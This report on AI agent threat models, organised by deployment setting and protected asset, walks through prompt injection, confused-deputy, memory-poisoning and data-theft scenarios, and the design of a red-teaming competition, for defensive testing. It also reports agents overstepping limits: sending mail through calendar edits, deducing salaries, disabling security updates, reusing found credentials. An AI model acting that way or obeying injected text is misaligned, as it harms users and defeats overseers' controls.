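# Threat models for AI agents by deployment setting and protected asset

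## What a threat model for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks for a user. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket and put the journey in a calendar, while a chatbot can only provide the timetable. To do this, the agent needs access to accounts, files or networks, and anyone who can influence it may be able to use that access too. A threat model sets out what needs protection in such a system, who might attack it and with what access, which channels the attack could come through, and where the trust boundaries between parts of the system lie. It also gives testers a list of attacks to try.

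Threat modeling is older than language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary entry *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence for a chosen subject, which may be a single piece of data, an application or a whole environment. The choice of subject matters a great deal for agents because the same model can be used in very different products. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked developers and researchers how threats vary with an agent's tools, deployment and hosting.

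### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment. The model reads this text and produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

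Tool output enters the same prompt as the user's instructions. Developers label the parts of the prompt with roles of different priority, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that the application joins these parts into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them. Training teaches the model to give some roles more weight, but nothing in the architecture enforces the ranking. A language model separates text to obey from text to read less firmly than a conventional program, which can store a stranger's text in a database field and never execute it.

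A requested tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so ordinary software can refuse the call regardless of what the model has read. Such a refusal is a deterministic control. Model training and classifiers that flag suspicious input are probabilistic controls because they work only some of the time.

### The parts of a threat model

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as something of value in a system that needs protection. For each threat, engineers following this guidance write down who the attacker is, what must already be true for the attack to work, what the attacker does, and what happens to the assets and users. This scheme also fits agents, though some of the entries are unfamiliar.

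Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting a threat model with the assets to be protected. It lists private data as well as the integrity of the agent's instructions and actions. *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, gives a longer list that includes files, stored credentials, the agent's memory, its spending limits and the records people need to reconstruct what happened.

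Possible attackers differ mainly in what they control. Li and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University distinguish people who supply content that the agent reads, suppliers of components such as tools, attackers on the network, insiders, and people with access to the user's device. Research papers usually cover only one of these types. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the attacker can write a web page, email or support ticket but cannot alter any code. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the attacker uses the same agent as the victim but has no special privileges or direct access to the agent's memory. A defence that removes hostile web content would not stop this attacker.

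Entry channels are the routes by which the attacker's material reaches the model or the harness: web pages, messages, files, tool results, stored memory, and other agents. Some channels change after the security review. Anthropic (2026) notes in its answer to NIST's request that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can alter its behaviour after a user has approved it, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect. An agent may also save a misleading statement to memory during routine work and act on it weeks later, long after any scanner has cleared the original document.

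A trust boundary separates parts of a system that engineers trust differently, and data or requests that cross it need checking. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* places an agent's tools and harness inside the boundary and the model outside, because the model's output may derive from an attacker's text. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on a defence that tracks where an agent's instructions came from, likewise gives no weight to the model's statement that an action is safe or that someone has approved it.

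The last part of a threat model is the consequence. Security engineers usually sort consequences into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Li and colleagues give examples of each for agents. Private data can leak through a tool's output. An agent can buy from one vendor when another sells the same quality for less, which damages integrity even though no file has changed. A failed component can leave other agents retrying until they exhaust a shared service. Microsoft warns against ranking these outcomes by multiplying severity by likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It advises prioritizing by severity and using likelihood to shape the response.

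### Tool calls, sessions, accounts and other assets

"The agent was compromised" can describe losses of very different sizes, so it helps to ask separately whether the attacker caused an action, obtained the login or took ownership of the account.

For a tool call, a threat model considers whether someone entitled to authorise that particular action did so. Suppose a customer-service agent holds a payment key and issues a refund to a destination that an attacker chose. The agent had permission to use the refund tool but no authority to issue this refund. A check that verifies only that the tool is on the permitted list would let the refund through.

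A session is a period in which a service treats the agent as its logged-in user, and the threat model covers what the agent can do during that period. An agent in a logged-in webmail page can read, search and forward any message there, however narrow its task. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes as a way to let agents act without the user's credentials. If the task can be done in that mode, the threat model doesn't need to include the session.

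The harm to an account depends on who controls it afterwards. If the same webmail agent changes the recovery address to one the attacker owns, ending the session no longer helps, because the attacker can reset the password and return without the agent. In an activity log, this small settings change looks less serious than a hundred forwarded messages, though it may do more lasting damage.

A threat model needs separate entries for data, credentials and code. Data can leak even while the owner still controls the account, and the leak may take several steps. *Agent libOS* considers an attacker who induces the model to combine actions that each look plausible but are dangerous together. A simple case would be reading a private file and then sending a message. A test that judges each tool call separately could pass both.

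Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that prove an identity to a service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber security agencies wrote, warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations never change them, share them among agents or protect them poorly. An attacker with a stolen key can act under the agent's identity and bypass the limits on its behaviour. Damage from altered code can appear well outside the session in which the agent made the change, because a source file may do nothing until a colleague runs it on another machine.

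### Five deployment settings

A threat model for an AI agent includes what the agent reads, which determines who can reach it, and what it can change, which determines how much an attacker can gain. It also includes whose authority the agent uses, because a service will generally accept any action that authority covers.

| Setting | What the agent reads | What it can change | Whose authority it uses |
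|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | The user's requests; the email, calendar and files that the user connects | Messages, bookings, purchases, calendar entries | One person's, through connected accounts |
| Browser | Any page it opens, including text by strangers | Forms, orders, posts and settings on websites | The user's, wherever the browser is logged in |
| Developer | Code repositories, documentation, command output | Source code, local files, whatever a command can alter | The developer's, often including keys on the machine |
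| Enterprise | Support tickets, internal documents, customer records, outside email | Records, payments, contracts, permissions | The organisation's, through an employee's login or the agent's own identity |
| Cloud | Job instructions, web content, code, messages from other agents | Files in a hosted workspace; remote services and infrastructure | The customer's or operator's, through keys and tokens |

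Of the settings in the table, browser agents are the most exposed to strangers. Anthropic calls the open web an unusually adversarial environment for an agent, and it released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers before offering it to all paying users. The greater danger for enterprise agents is having more authority than the task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

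Where an agent is hosted affects the threats it faces, even if the underlying model stays the same. According to Li and colleagues, a cloud-hosted agent with a remote browser adds a trust boundary and is more exposed to the network. An agent on an organisation's own premises is less exposed to the network but faces more risk from insiders and faulty configuration. If the agent runs on a personal device and its owner reaches it through a private tunnel, its security depends largely on the security of the device and the tunnel.

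Products often span several rows. Codex is available as a program on the developer's machine, a code editor extension and a cloud service, and Bolin notes that all three use the same harness. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, connects a model to local files and to messaging services such as WhatsApp, so it has the channels of a consumer agent and some of the access of a developer's agent. The same product can also be used in different settings. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of one agent on a corporate laptop and on a personal phone, where it can access different data and the stakes differ. A particular configuration, with its tools, logins and network access written down, is therefore a much better unit for a threat model than a product name.

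### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the lack of a clear boundary between instructions and data. In a direct prompt injection, the user's own input tries to override the agent's higher-priority instructions, such as the operator's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to a user whose agent handles their email. The agent reads the message, then collects sensitive emails and forwards them to the stranger. The attack requires no mistake by the user, who may never see the instructions.

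Direct and indirect prompt injection have different victims. An indirect attacker acts with the authority of an innocent user, so the attack is a concern wherever an agent reads outside material. A direct attacker is the user, so if the agent can do only what that person could do anyway, a successful injection gains the attacker little beyond escape from the operator's rules. It gains much more when the agent has greater privileges than the user or also serves other people. The memory-poisoning paper covers an agent that serves several people, where one user's messages leave false records in the agent's memory that affect later answers to someone else.

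Excess privilege can also cause harm without anyone overriding the agent's instructions. The six agencies describe an update agent with broad write access to company devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it, in one request, to install a security patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is led to misuse its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

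### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. NIST's request has a separate category for uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anthropic gives three examples. A user asks an agent to delete emails from the past month and from a particular sender, meaning only those that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes all that meet either. An agent without email access finds that it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. The six agencies add the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts.

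Sources disagree about how to classify failures without an adversary. Li and colleagues count them as ordinary violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability, with causes such as model errors and faulty configuration. Anthropic argues that these categories do not fit, since in the salary case the agent read only documents it had permission to read. That argument is persuasive for the salary case but weaker for the deleted emails, which are a loss of data whatever the cause. Under either classification, a tester has no attacker's goal to check against, so somebody has to decide what the user meant to allow, which cannot be determined from the permissions alone.

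Most of the threat model still applies without an attacker, since the assets, boundaries and consequences stay the same. For example, a limit on bulk deletion protects an inbox whether the agent misreads a request or follows a prompt injection, while a filter for hostile text would protect it only from the injection.

### The same injection in two agents

The Frontier Model Forum's brief compares two agents that receive the same prompt injection. One has narrow tool permissions and runs in a tight sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what a program can reach. The other has broad access to the filesystem and to stored credentials. Anthropic had made the same comparison three months earlier in its answer to NIST, where it said that the failure is identical in both cases but the consequences differ.

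Suppose both agents summarise documents, and one document contains an instruction, planted by a stranger, to gather confidential files and send them out. The attacker and the entry channel are the same in both cases. If both agents use the same model, it may follow the instruction equally readily in each, and a test of the model alone would give both agents the same score.

The two agents differ in their assets and trust boundaries. The sandboxed agent can reach only the documents in its working folder, while the other can reach everything in the user's files, along with the credentials. Ordinary software blocks the first agent from opening files outside the folder or connecting to unapproved network destinations, so the attacker needs a further weakness, such as a gap in the sandbox. If the second agent's harness makes no check of its own, only the model's judgement protects the credentials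 from the stranger's document.

The likely consequence for the first agent is a false summary, which does limited harm, although a reader may act on it. The second agent may leak private files or make unauthorised changes to the system. If it also gives up a credential, the attacker can return after the agent has stopped, so a single tool call may put control of an account at risk.

The comparison is based on design rather than measurement, and it depends on the sandbox covering everything the agent can do, which it often does not. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A coding agent with a sandboxed command line and an unrestricted connection to a mailbox falls somewhere between the Forum's two cases. *Agent libOS* similarly notes that a refusal in a test proves only that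 the system blocked one action on one route, and another route might still have the same effect.

Narrow access also limits what an agent can do. Anthropic observes that an agent for a single workflow can have a restricted set of tools, while one that must handle whatever the user asks needs broader access and so relies more on other defences.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A framework is an organised list of threats and recommended defences. Readers can use it to see which scenarios specialists consider possible and to check whether a test plan has left one out, but not to estimate how often those scenarios happen. Anthropic, for example, says the threats in its answer to NIST come from its own research and from staged attacks on its systems, not from observed incidents.

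In controlled tests, researchers run chosen attacks on a chosen agent and count the outcomes. These tests can compare models or defences under equal conditions, provided that readers know what counted as success. In a post on evaluating agents, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote. *AGATE*, in experiments with sanitised attacks, relies instead on the recorded arguments and destination of the tool call, which is safer but measures the attempt rather than the damage. Li and colleagues caution that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is, because a defence that blocks known patterns often fails against an adaptive attack, which is developed against that particular defence.

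Case reports describe an attack or failure in a real product, found by a researcher or suffered by a user. One good report shows that a route to harm exists, and that route may be one that tests of the model would never cover. Li and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in a local agent that let an attacker run code on the user's machine after a single click. The attack did not involve the language model. Case reports cannot show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many similar systems were unaffected or how many incidents went unreported.

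Monitoring data come from agents in actual use and can show how often something happens there, within the limits of what the monitor detects. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of how often attacks occur. Suppose one item in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags one harmless item in 1,000. Among 100,000 items, it will raise about 101 alarms, of which one is real.

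Surveys record what people report about their own organisations, including which agents they run and which incidents they noticed. An organisation that never detected an intrusion will report in good faith that it had none. Collections of opinion are similar to surveys. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among those who answered NIST that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. The respondents chose to reply, and several of them sell agents, so the agreement is evidence of what interested specialists believe.

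## How published frameworks sort threats by setting and asset

Published frameworks for agent security cover many of the same threats but group them differently. A framework may group threats by the weakness that allows them, the part of the system where a control would sit, the attacker's technique, or whose permission an action needs. The grouping affects which tests a reader is likely to think of. None of the frameworks below has separate lists for consumer, browser, developer, enterprise and cloud agents, so testers have to work out which entries matter in each setting.

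### Five categories of risk

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance with the broadest official list of threats. The list has five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, so it fits enterprise and cloud agents better than a shopping assistant on someone's phone.

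Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises that component can use account functions that should require a permission check on every request, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

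Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in an unintended way as well as agents that an attacker manipulates. The update agent that deleted firewall logs is an example. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. The agencies describe a small coordination flaw that makes agents keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to each other until resources run short. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept as true, and one selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Accountability risks concern what people can find out afterwards. If several agents share the work of approving a payment and each keeps a partial log, nobody may be able to tell which decision caused a wrong approval.

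These categories overlap considerably. The support-ticket case appears under design and configuration, but the damage also depends on excessive access and on trust between agents. A test plan with one scenario per category could therefore look complete but test the same weakness five times. Accountability differs from the other categories because an attacker gains nothing directly from a poor log. It matters because it determines how long the attack can continue. A tester can cover it by checking whether the records identify both who requested an action and which agent carried it out.

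The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that some repetitive work would be better eliminated than automated. The advice to keep to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of their guidance, which includes requiring approval from several agents and a human for high-stakes actions, and with their observation that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence. It makes most sense as a starting point for new deployments, because the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages. Whether a use is low-risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task. The agencies' calendar bot, for example, is not low-risk even though arranging a meeting is harmless, because it can see everyone's appointments.

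The agencies also write that existing evaluations of agent security can give different results after minor wording changes, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real deployments. They want benchmarks for new domains and realistic deployment contexts, with scenarios drawn from a threat model. They advise testers to vary the agent's autonomy, its tools, the presence of other agents and the timing of the evaluation, since agents may change their behaviour during a test.

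### A confused deputy in procurement

The agencies' example of a privilege risk is an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions without checking them.

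An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully written requests. The requests lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off because the agent has permission for each action. The audit log entries look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing procurement work, so the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

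The agent is a confused deputy here because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The finance system confirms that the procurement agent may approve a payment but doesn't check who wanted it. Several of the agencies' recommendations would stop the attack at different points: narrower access at the start, a fresh permission check for every request, credentials granted only when a privileged action needs them, and human approval before a high-impact action. Better detection of hostile text would help only if a detector could recognise the text used in the attack.

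The scenario combines two attacks that a tester should separate. The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges through the tool and also exploits them through crafted requests. If the compromised tool can use the agent's credentials directly, the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model. Li and colleagues describe such an arrangement in OpenClaw, where plugins run in the same process as the central gateway and have its privileges. A prompt injection test would miss this attack, however resistant the model was to injection.

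Either a person or a program can misuse the deputy. For example, an employee can ask an agent for records that the employee is not allowed to see. In systems with several agents, Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can manipulate an outer agent into instructing a more privileged inner one, and that an agent with few privileges can get a more powerful peer to act for it. An access rule that would have stopped a single agent then has no effect, because each agent stays within its own permissions. Li and colleagues also point out that current standards for communication between agents mainly cover authentication and secure transport, and do not yet specify how one agent may delegate authority to another.

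### Controls by layer and by responsible party

The Frontier Model Forum groups defenses by the part of the system where developers can apply them. At the model layer, developers train the model to prioritize security and to rank instructions by source. The system layer contains deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and limits on files and network traffic, and probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that examine inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity. The harness handles every action, so it is a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement. At the tool layer, some developers route outside integrations through directories of vetted tools and suggest testing any others in a sandbox before giving them access to real data.

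This arrangement helps testers find out why an attack succeeded. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned document and sends a file to a stranger. The model followed the wrong instruction, the harness passed on the tool call, and the network policy allowed the connection. A tester who records only the final outcome cannot tell the owner which of these to repair. Memory makes the cause harder to trace because the harness can return hostile text to the model in a later task.

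The Forum also divides responsibility. Model developers anticipate likely uses and work on making the model resistant to prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, can sandbox it, apply least privilege, monitor its activity and keep audit logs. Users decide which tasks to hand over and which permissions to grant, and the possible damage grows with those permissions. The Forum adds suppliers of tools and harnesses, as well as outside parties such as merchants, whose sites may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has.

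Who can act on this advice depends on the setting. An enterprise can restrict network routes and issue a separate identity for each agent. A person using a consumer app can usually disconnect an account or refuse a permission, but cannot control the provider's sandbox. Developers who run a coding agent on their own machines may be both user and deployer. Responsibility can also shift during use. The vetted directories that the Forum describes still let users and enterprises add their own tools, which the vetting does not cover.

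### NIST's settings and attack techniques

In question 1(b) of its January 2026 request for information, NIST asked how threats vary with model capability, the software around the model, tools, use case, deployment method and hosting context. It distinguished internal from external deployment, and components on an organisation's premises from those in the cloud or at the edge of a network. In question 2(b), it asked how the effectiveness of controls varies with much the same factors, excluding hosting. In question 3(b), it assumed that some threats do not apply to every agent and asked how to assess a particular system.

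However, NIST did not treat variation between settings as its most urgent subject. It gave respondents with limited time a list of nine questions to answer first, which includes 3(b) but not 1(b) or 2(b). Some responses still addressed settings in detail. Li and colleagues, for example, describe the exposure of OpenClaw's web interface to the internet as a hosting decision rather than a model decision.

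According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents most often wanted NIST to add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several industry and research groups took this position. Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement among respondents that the basic principles of cyber security still apply to agents but need adaptation. The six agencies similarly advise organisations to manage AI security within their established cyber security frameworks.

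NIST was already working on such additions. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to different types of AI use. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. It proposes five overlays:

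- using and adapting generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST comes closest to sorting by setting with these categories, but they describe the type of system rather than where it runs. A browser agent and a coding agent would both fall under "single agent", even though they have different entry channels and assets. The separate category for several agents makes more sense because authority can pass from one agent to the next. As of 20 October 2026, the project listed an annotated outline for predictive AI but no draft overlay for either agent category, so testers did not yet have NIST's selection of controls for agents.

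NIST has made more progress with attack techniques. In November 2026, it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks against them (NIST, 2026). The taxonomy sorts attacks by machine learning method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. NIST staff are also writing about agent identity, which made the log entries look legitimate in the procurement case. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents.

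### OWASP's lists

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), known for its lists of common software risks, has a 2025 list for language models and generative AI applications and a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The six agencies list both as resources. For threat modelling, they recommend MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's work on generative AI.

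They also warn that the 2025 OWASP list and ATLAS focus on weaknesses of language models and may omit some attacks unique to agents. An organisation that based its test plan on the 2025 list should therefore compare the plan with the agentic list. It should not expect ten entries to cover every threat, because a short general list cannot include a particular product's tools, logins and network routes.

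### When the same tool call is a violation

A list of forbidden actions works badly for agents because the same tool call can be correct in one run and harmful in another. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a particular file. The instruction is legitimate if an authorised user wants old files cleared away, but it is an attack if the same words come from an unauthorised source while the agent is doing something else. A filter on that instruction would either block the clean-up or allow the attack.

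One paper proposes judging each action against its execution context, which has six parts: the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the currently authenticated sources, and a permission graph. The graph records which sources may access or influence which others. For instance, it may connect a user to her own calendar but not to a colleague's. An action is secure only if four properties hold in that context. The paper illustrates these properties with a cooking assistant.

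**Task alignment** means that the agent's course of action serves an objective that the user has authorised and that the agent may pursue. If the user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients, searching recipes and checking the pantry both serve that objective. Buying a new pan because the recipe recommends one does not, so an agent can violate task alignment without an attacker being involved.

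**Action alignment** applies the same test to each step. An assistant asked to suggest recipes fails it by looking up the user's medical records, even though it is still working on recipes and may have permission to open the records.

**Source authorization** requires the agent's instructions to come from authenticated sources. If an agent pays with a particular card because of instructions on a recipe website, the purchase may still fit the user's request, but the choice of card came from an unauthorized source.

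**Data isolation** requires information to move only where the permission graph allows. The assistant would break this rule if it mentioned one user's grocery budget to another user.

The properties also define familiar attacks more exactly. Under the paper's definition, an email that makes a summarising agent send out customer data is an indirect prompt injection because the sender lacks authority and the action doesn't serve the task. Text from a stranger doesn't qualify merely because it contains an instruction. A recipe that tells the agent to bake something at 350°F is harmless when the user asked the agent to follow it. The table gives further cases from Siu and colleagues.

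| Attack | Property that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Task alignment | A customer persuades a service agent to reveal a pricing method that its operator keeps secret |
| Confused deputy | Source authorization | An employee obtains salary records through an agent that can open a database closed to the employee |
| Leak between users or sessions | Data isolation | A service agent tells one customer another customer's balance |
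| Compromised tool | Task alignment | A shopping tool redirects an order and returns a false confirmation |
| Memory poisoning | Source authorization | A document leaves a false note that a user has administrator rights |

Several of these cases would be judged differently in another context. An internal auditor might be entitled to the pricing method, and a customer is entitled to hear her own balance. The compromised shopping tool is harder to catch because the agent calls it correctly and the harm occurs inside the tool. A test that checks only the call's arguments would pass the agent even though the goods went to the attacker.

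The paper expresses the four properties as a formula, which in words is:

*secure = task alignment AND action alignment AND (authenticated source OR action alignment) AND data isolation*

The "or" is meant to let an agent follow a recipe without committing a violation. But the formula already requires action alignment, so the bracketed condition is true whenever the rest of the formula is, and source authorization has no effect. The payment card would then pass, since the paper treats the purchase as serving the user's objective. Data isolation may not block it either, because the legitimate ingredient list also goes from the recipe website to the shop. The written definition is stricter and more useful for testing. Under it, a tester would check both whether the action fits the task and who chose the card, recipient or destination account.

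Checking the properties in a running agent is difficult. The paper assumes five ideal functions, called oracles. One identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for an action, another traces where those inputs came from, and the other three judge the objectives of the prompt, the course of action and the individual step. No existing system does all this reliably. Identifying which input caused a model's action is an open research problem, and a second model that judges whether an action serves the task may be vulnerable to attack. In a controlled test, the designer writes the user's request and plants the hostile text, so much of this information is available without an oracle.

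Siu and colleagues write that existing benchmarks rarely specify which sources are authenticated, what the user has authorised or where data may go. The benchmarks also tend to clear the agent's memory between tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sees administrator credentials while debugging a test system, then uses them four days later for an unrelated check on the live system. A benchmark that treats the two days as separate tasks cannot detect this reuse, so the scenario has to span at least two sessions.

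The study acknowledges gaps in its framework. The framework covers one agent working for one authenticated user, so it doesn't settle what should happen when the procurement agent delegates to another agent. It leaves out attacks that exhaust a service's resources. It can also miss harm that builds up over several individually acceptable steps, such as copying a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opening that folder to everyone. The study matches the attacks in 87 papers to the four properties, but it doesn't claim that these properties are sufficient.

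### The lethal trifecta

A much simpler framework is based only on an agent's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make theft of private data much more likely: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

The email agent from the previous section has all three, and the attack needs them all. If the agent didn't read strangers' messages, the attacker couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't open the inbox, it would have nothing valuable to send, and if it couldn't communicate externally, it would have no way to send the data out.

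One proposal is therefore that no agent should have all three at once while defences against prompt injection remain immature. The rule is attractive because it does not depend on recognising an attack. A developer can check an agent's tools and connections before any attack, and ordinary software can enforce the limit. The check must also cover memory. If an agent reads a stranger's document on Monday and saves part of it, that untrusted content is still in its memory after the developer removes its web access on Tuesday.

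Many agents are useful because they combine these capabilities. People want an email agent, for example, to read new messages, look up old ones and reply. The Forum accepts that restricting an agent may make it less useful and leaves deployers to weigh the loss. It suggests considering the full ban for higher-risk uses. For email, it offers narrower limits, such as letting the agent process only messages from trusted senders, open only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients.

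These limits preserve more of the product's functions than the rule does, but they protect less reliably. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text, or an attacker may take over the colleague's account. A list of approved recipients works only if it covers every channel through which data can leave. The Forum notes that an agent can leak data by opening a web address that contains it, which is why some developers stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed. Testers should therefore try every outgoing channel, including those that don't look like messages.

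Another way to preserve usefulness is to split the capabilities within one product. In CaMeL, a design that both the Forum and Li and colleagues describe, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted material but cannot direct the plan. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the rules on its use. This answers the objection better than shortening the list of recipients, but someone must define the legitimate sequences of actions in advance, which is hard when users can ask for anything. The experiments on defences can show how well such designs work in practice.

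The trifecta is also a test for only one kind of harm, the loss of private data. An agent that reads support tickets and can delete customer records is dangerous even if it cannot contact anyone outside. Stopping the procurement agent from sending email would not stop it from approving a false payment inside the finance system. For assets such as records and payments, the dangerous combination is untrusted content and the power to change something valuable.

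The rule limits agents more in some settings than in others. A logged-in browser agent usually has all three capabilities as soon as it opens a stranger's page, since it can read the user's account and submit forms. A cloud agent that summarises a fixed set of files can often work almost as well without an outside connection. Enterprise agents fall in between, because an organisation can sometimes give outside correspondence to one agent and internal records to another, as long as the first cannot instruct the second.

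### Starting from the setting, the asset or the attack

The frameworks lead to different test plans for the same product. Suppose a customer-service agent reads tickets from the public and can issue refunds. A tester who starts from the setting would first record that strangers write the tickets, that the agent uses the organisation's authority, and which host it runs on. These facts rule out some attacks, such as those through a user's browser, and direct attention to the agent's identity and its connections to other systems, but they don't yet define what counts as a failed test.

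When a tester starts from the asset, failure is clearly defined as money going to someone who was not entitled to it. The tester then looks for every route to that result, including a hostile ticket, a dishonest employee, a compromised tool and an honest mistake by the agent. The permission graph of Siu and colleagues helps here because it separates the agent's access from that of the person asking. However, starting from the asset protects only the assets that someone remembered to list. A team that thinks mainly about money may forget the customer records that the agent reads while processing each refund.

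Testers can use a catalogue of attack techniques, such as NIST's draft, to vary their tests. For example, they can try poisoned memory as well as a hostile ticket, or an attacker who knows the agent's instructions as well as one who does not. Testers who rely only on the catalogue are more likely to measure whether the model followed an injected instruction, even if the agent had no power to do harm. They are also less likely to consider a refund that goes wrong because the agent misunderstood an honest customer.

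For most products, it is best to start with the asset, because it determines what counts as success for the attacker. The setting then determines which routes are open, and a catalogue of techniques helps identify the attacks along each route. Sorting threats by layer is useful afterwards, when the owner needs to know what to fix. A more specific model for browsers, based on trust zones, is best discussed with the reported attacks on browser agents.

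None of these frameworks gives how likely an attack is to succeed or how often it has happened. The agencies' procurement case is an illustration, so it has no date, victim or amount of money. The 87 papers behind the four properties show what researchers chose to study, and researchers may write many papers about an attack because it is easy to demonstrate, even if it is not common. The six agencies acknowledge that threat intelligence about agents is still developing and that industry reports concentrate on misuse of AI platforms.

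## Competitions and public tests that compare settings

Controlled tests can provide the attack success rates that frameworks lack. Most cover only one kind of agent, so they can't show whether, say, a coding agent is easier to attack than an email assistant. The largest public test to cover several kinds was a three-week competition held by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

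The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Anthropic proposed it, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among those tested, co-wrote the paper. The organisers replaced the models' names with random labels that differed for each participant, so that reputations would not influence the attacks.

### What the attackers knew and controlled

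The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, agents used tools for tasks in areas such as shopping, health care, finance and home automation. In 15, coding agents worked in software repositories. In the other 8, computer-use agents looked at screenshots and operated a mouse and keyboard. These groups match deployment settings only loosely. The tool-use agents resemble consumer and enterprise products, and the coding agents resemble developer tools. The computer-use agents come closest to browser agents, although some of the pages they used were moderation dashboards and approval forms meant for a company's staff. None of the groups was designed to represent cloud agents.

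Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the attacker controlled a fixed part of one item the agent was about to read, such as a code comment, a product review or an advertisement. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent email. The attacker writes part of a marketing message and tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the user's task so that an agent could not reject them just for being out of place.

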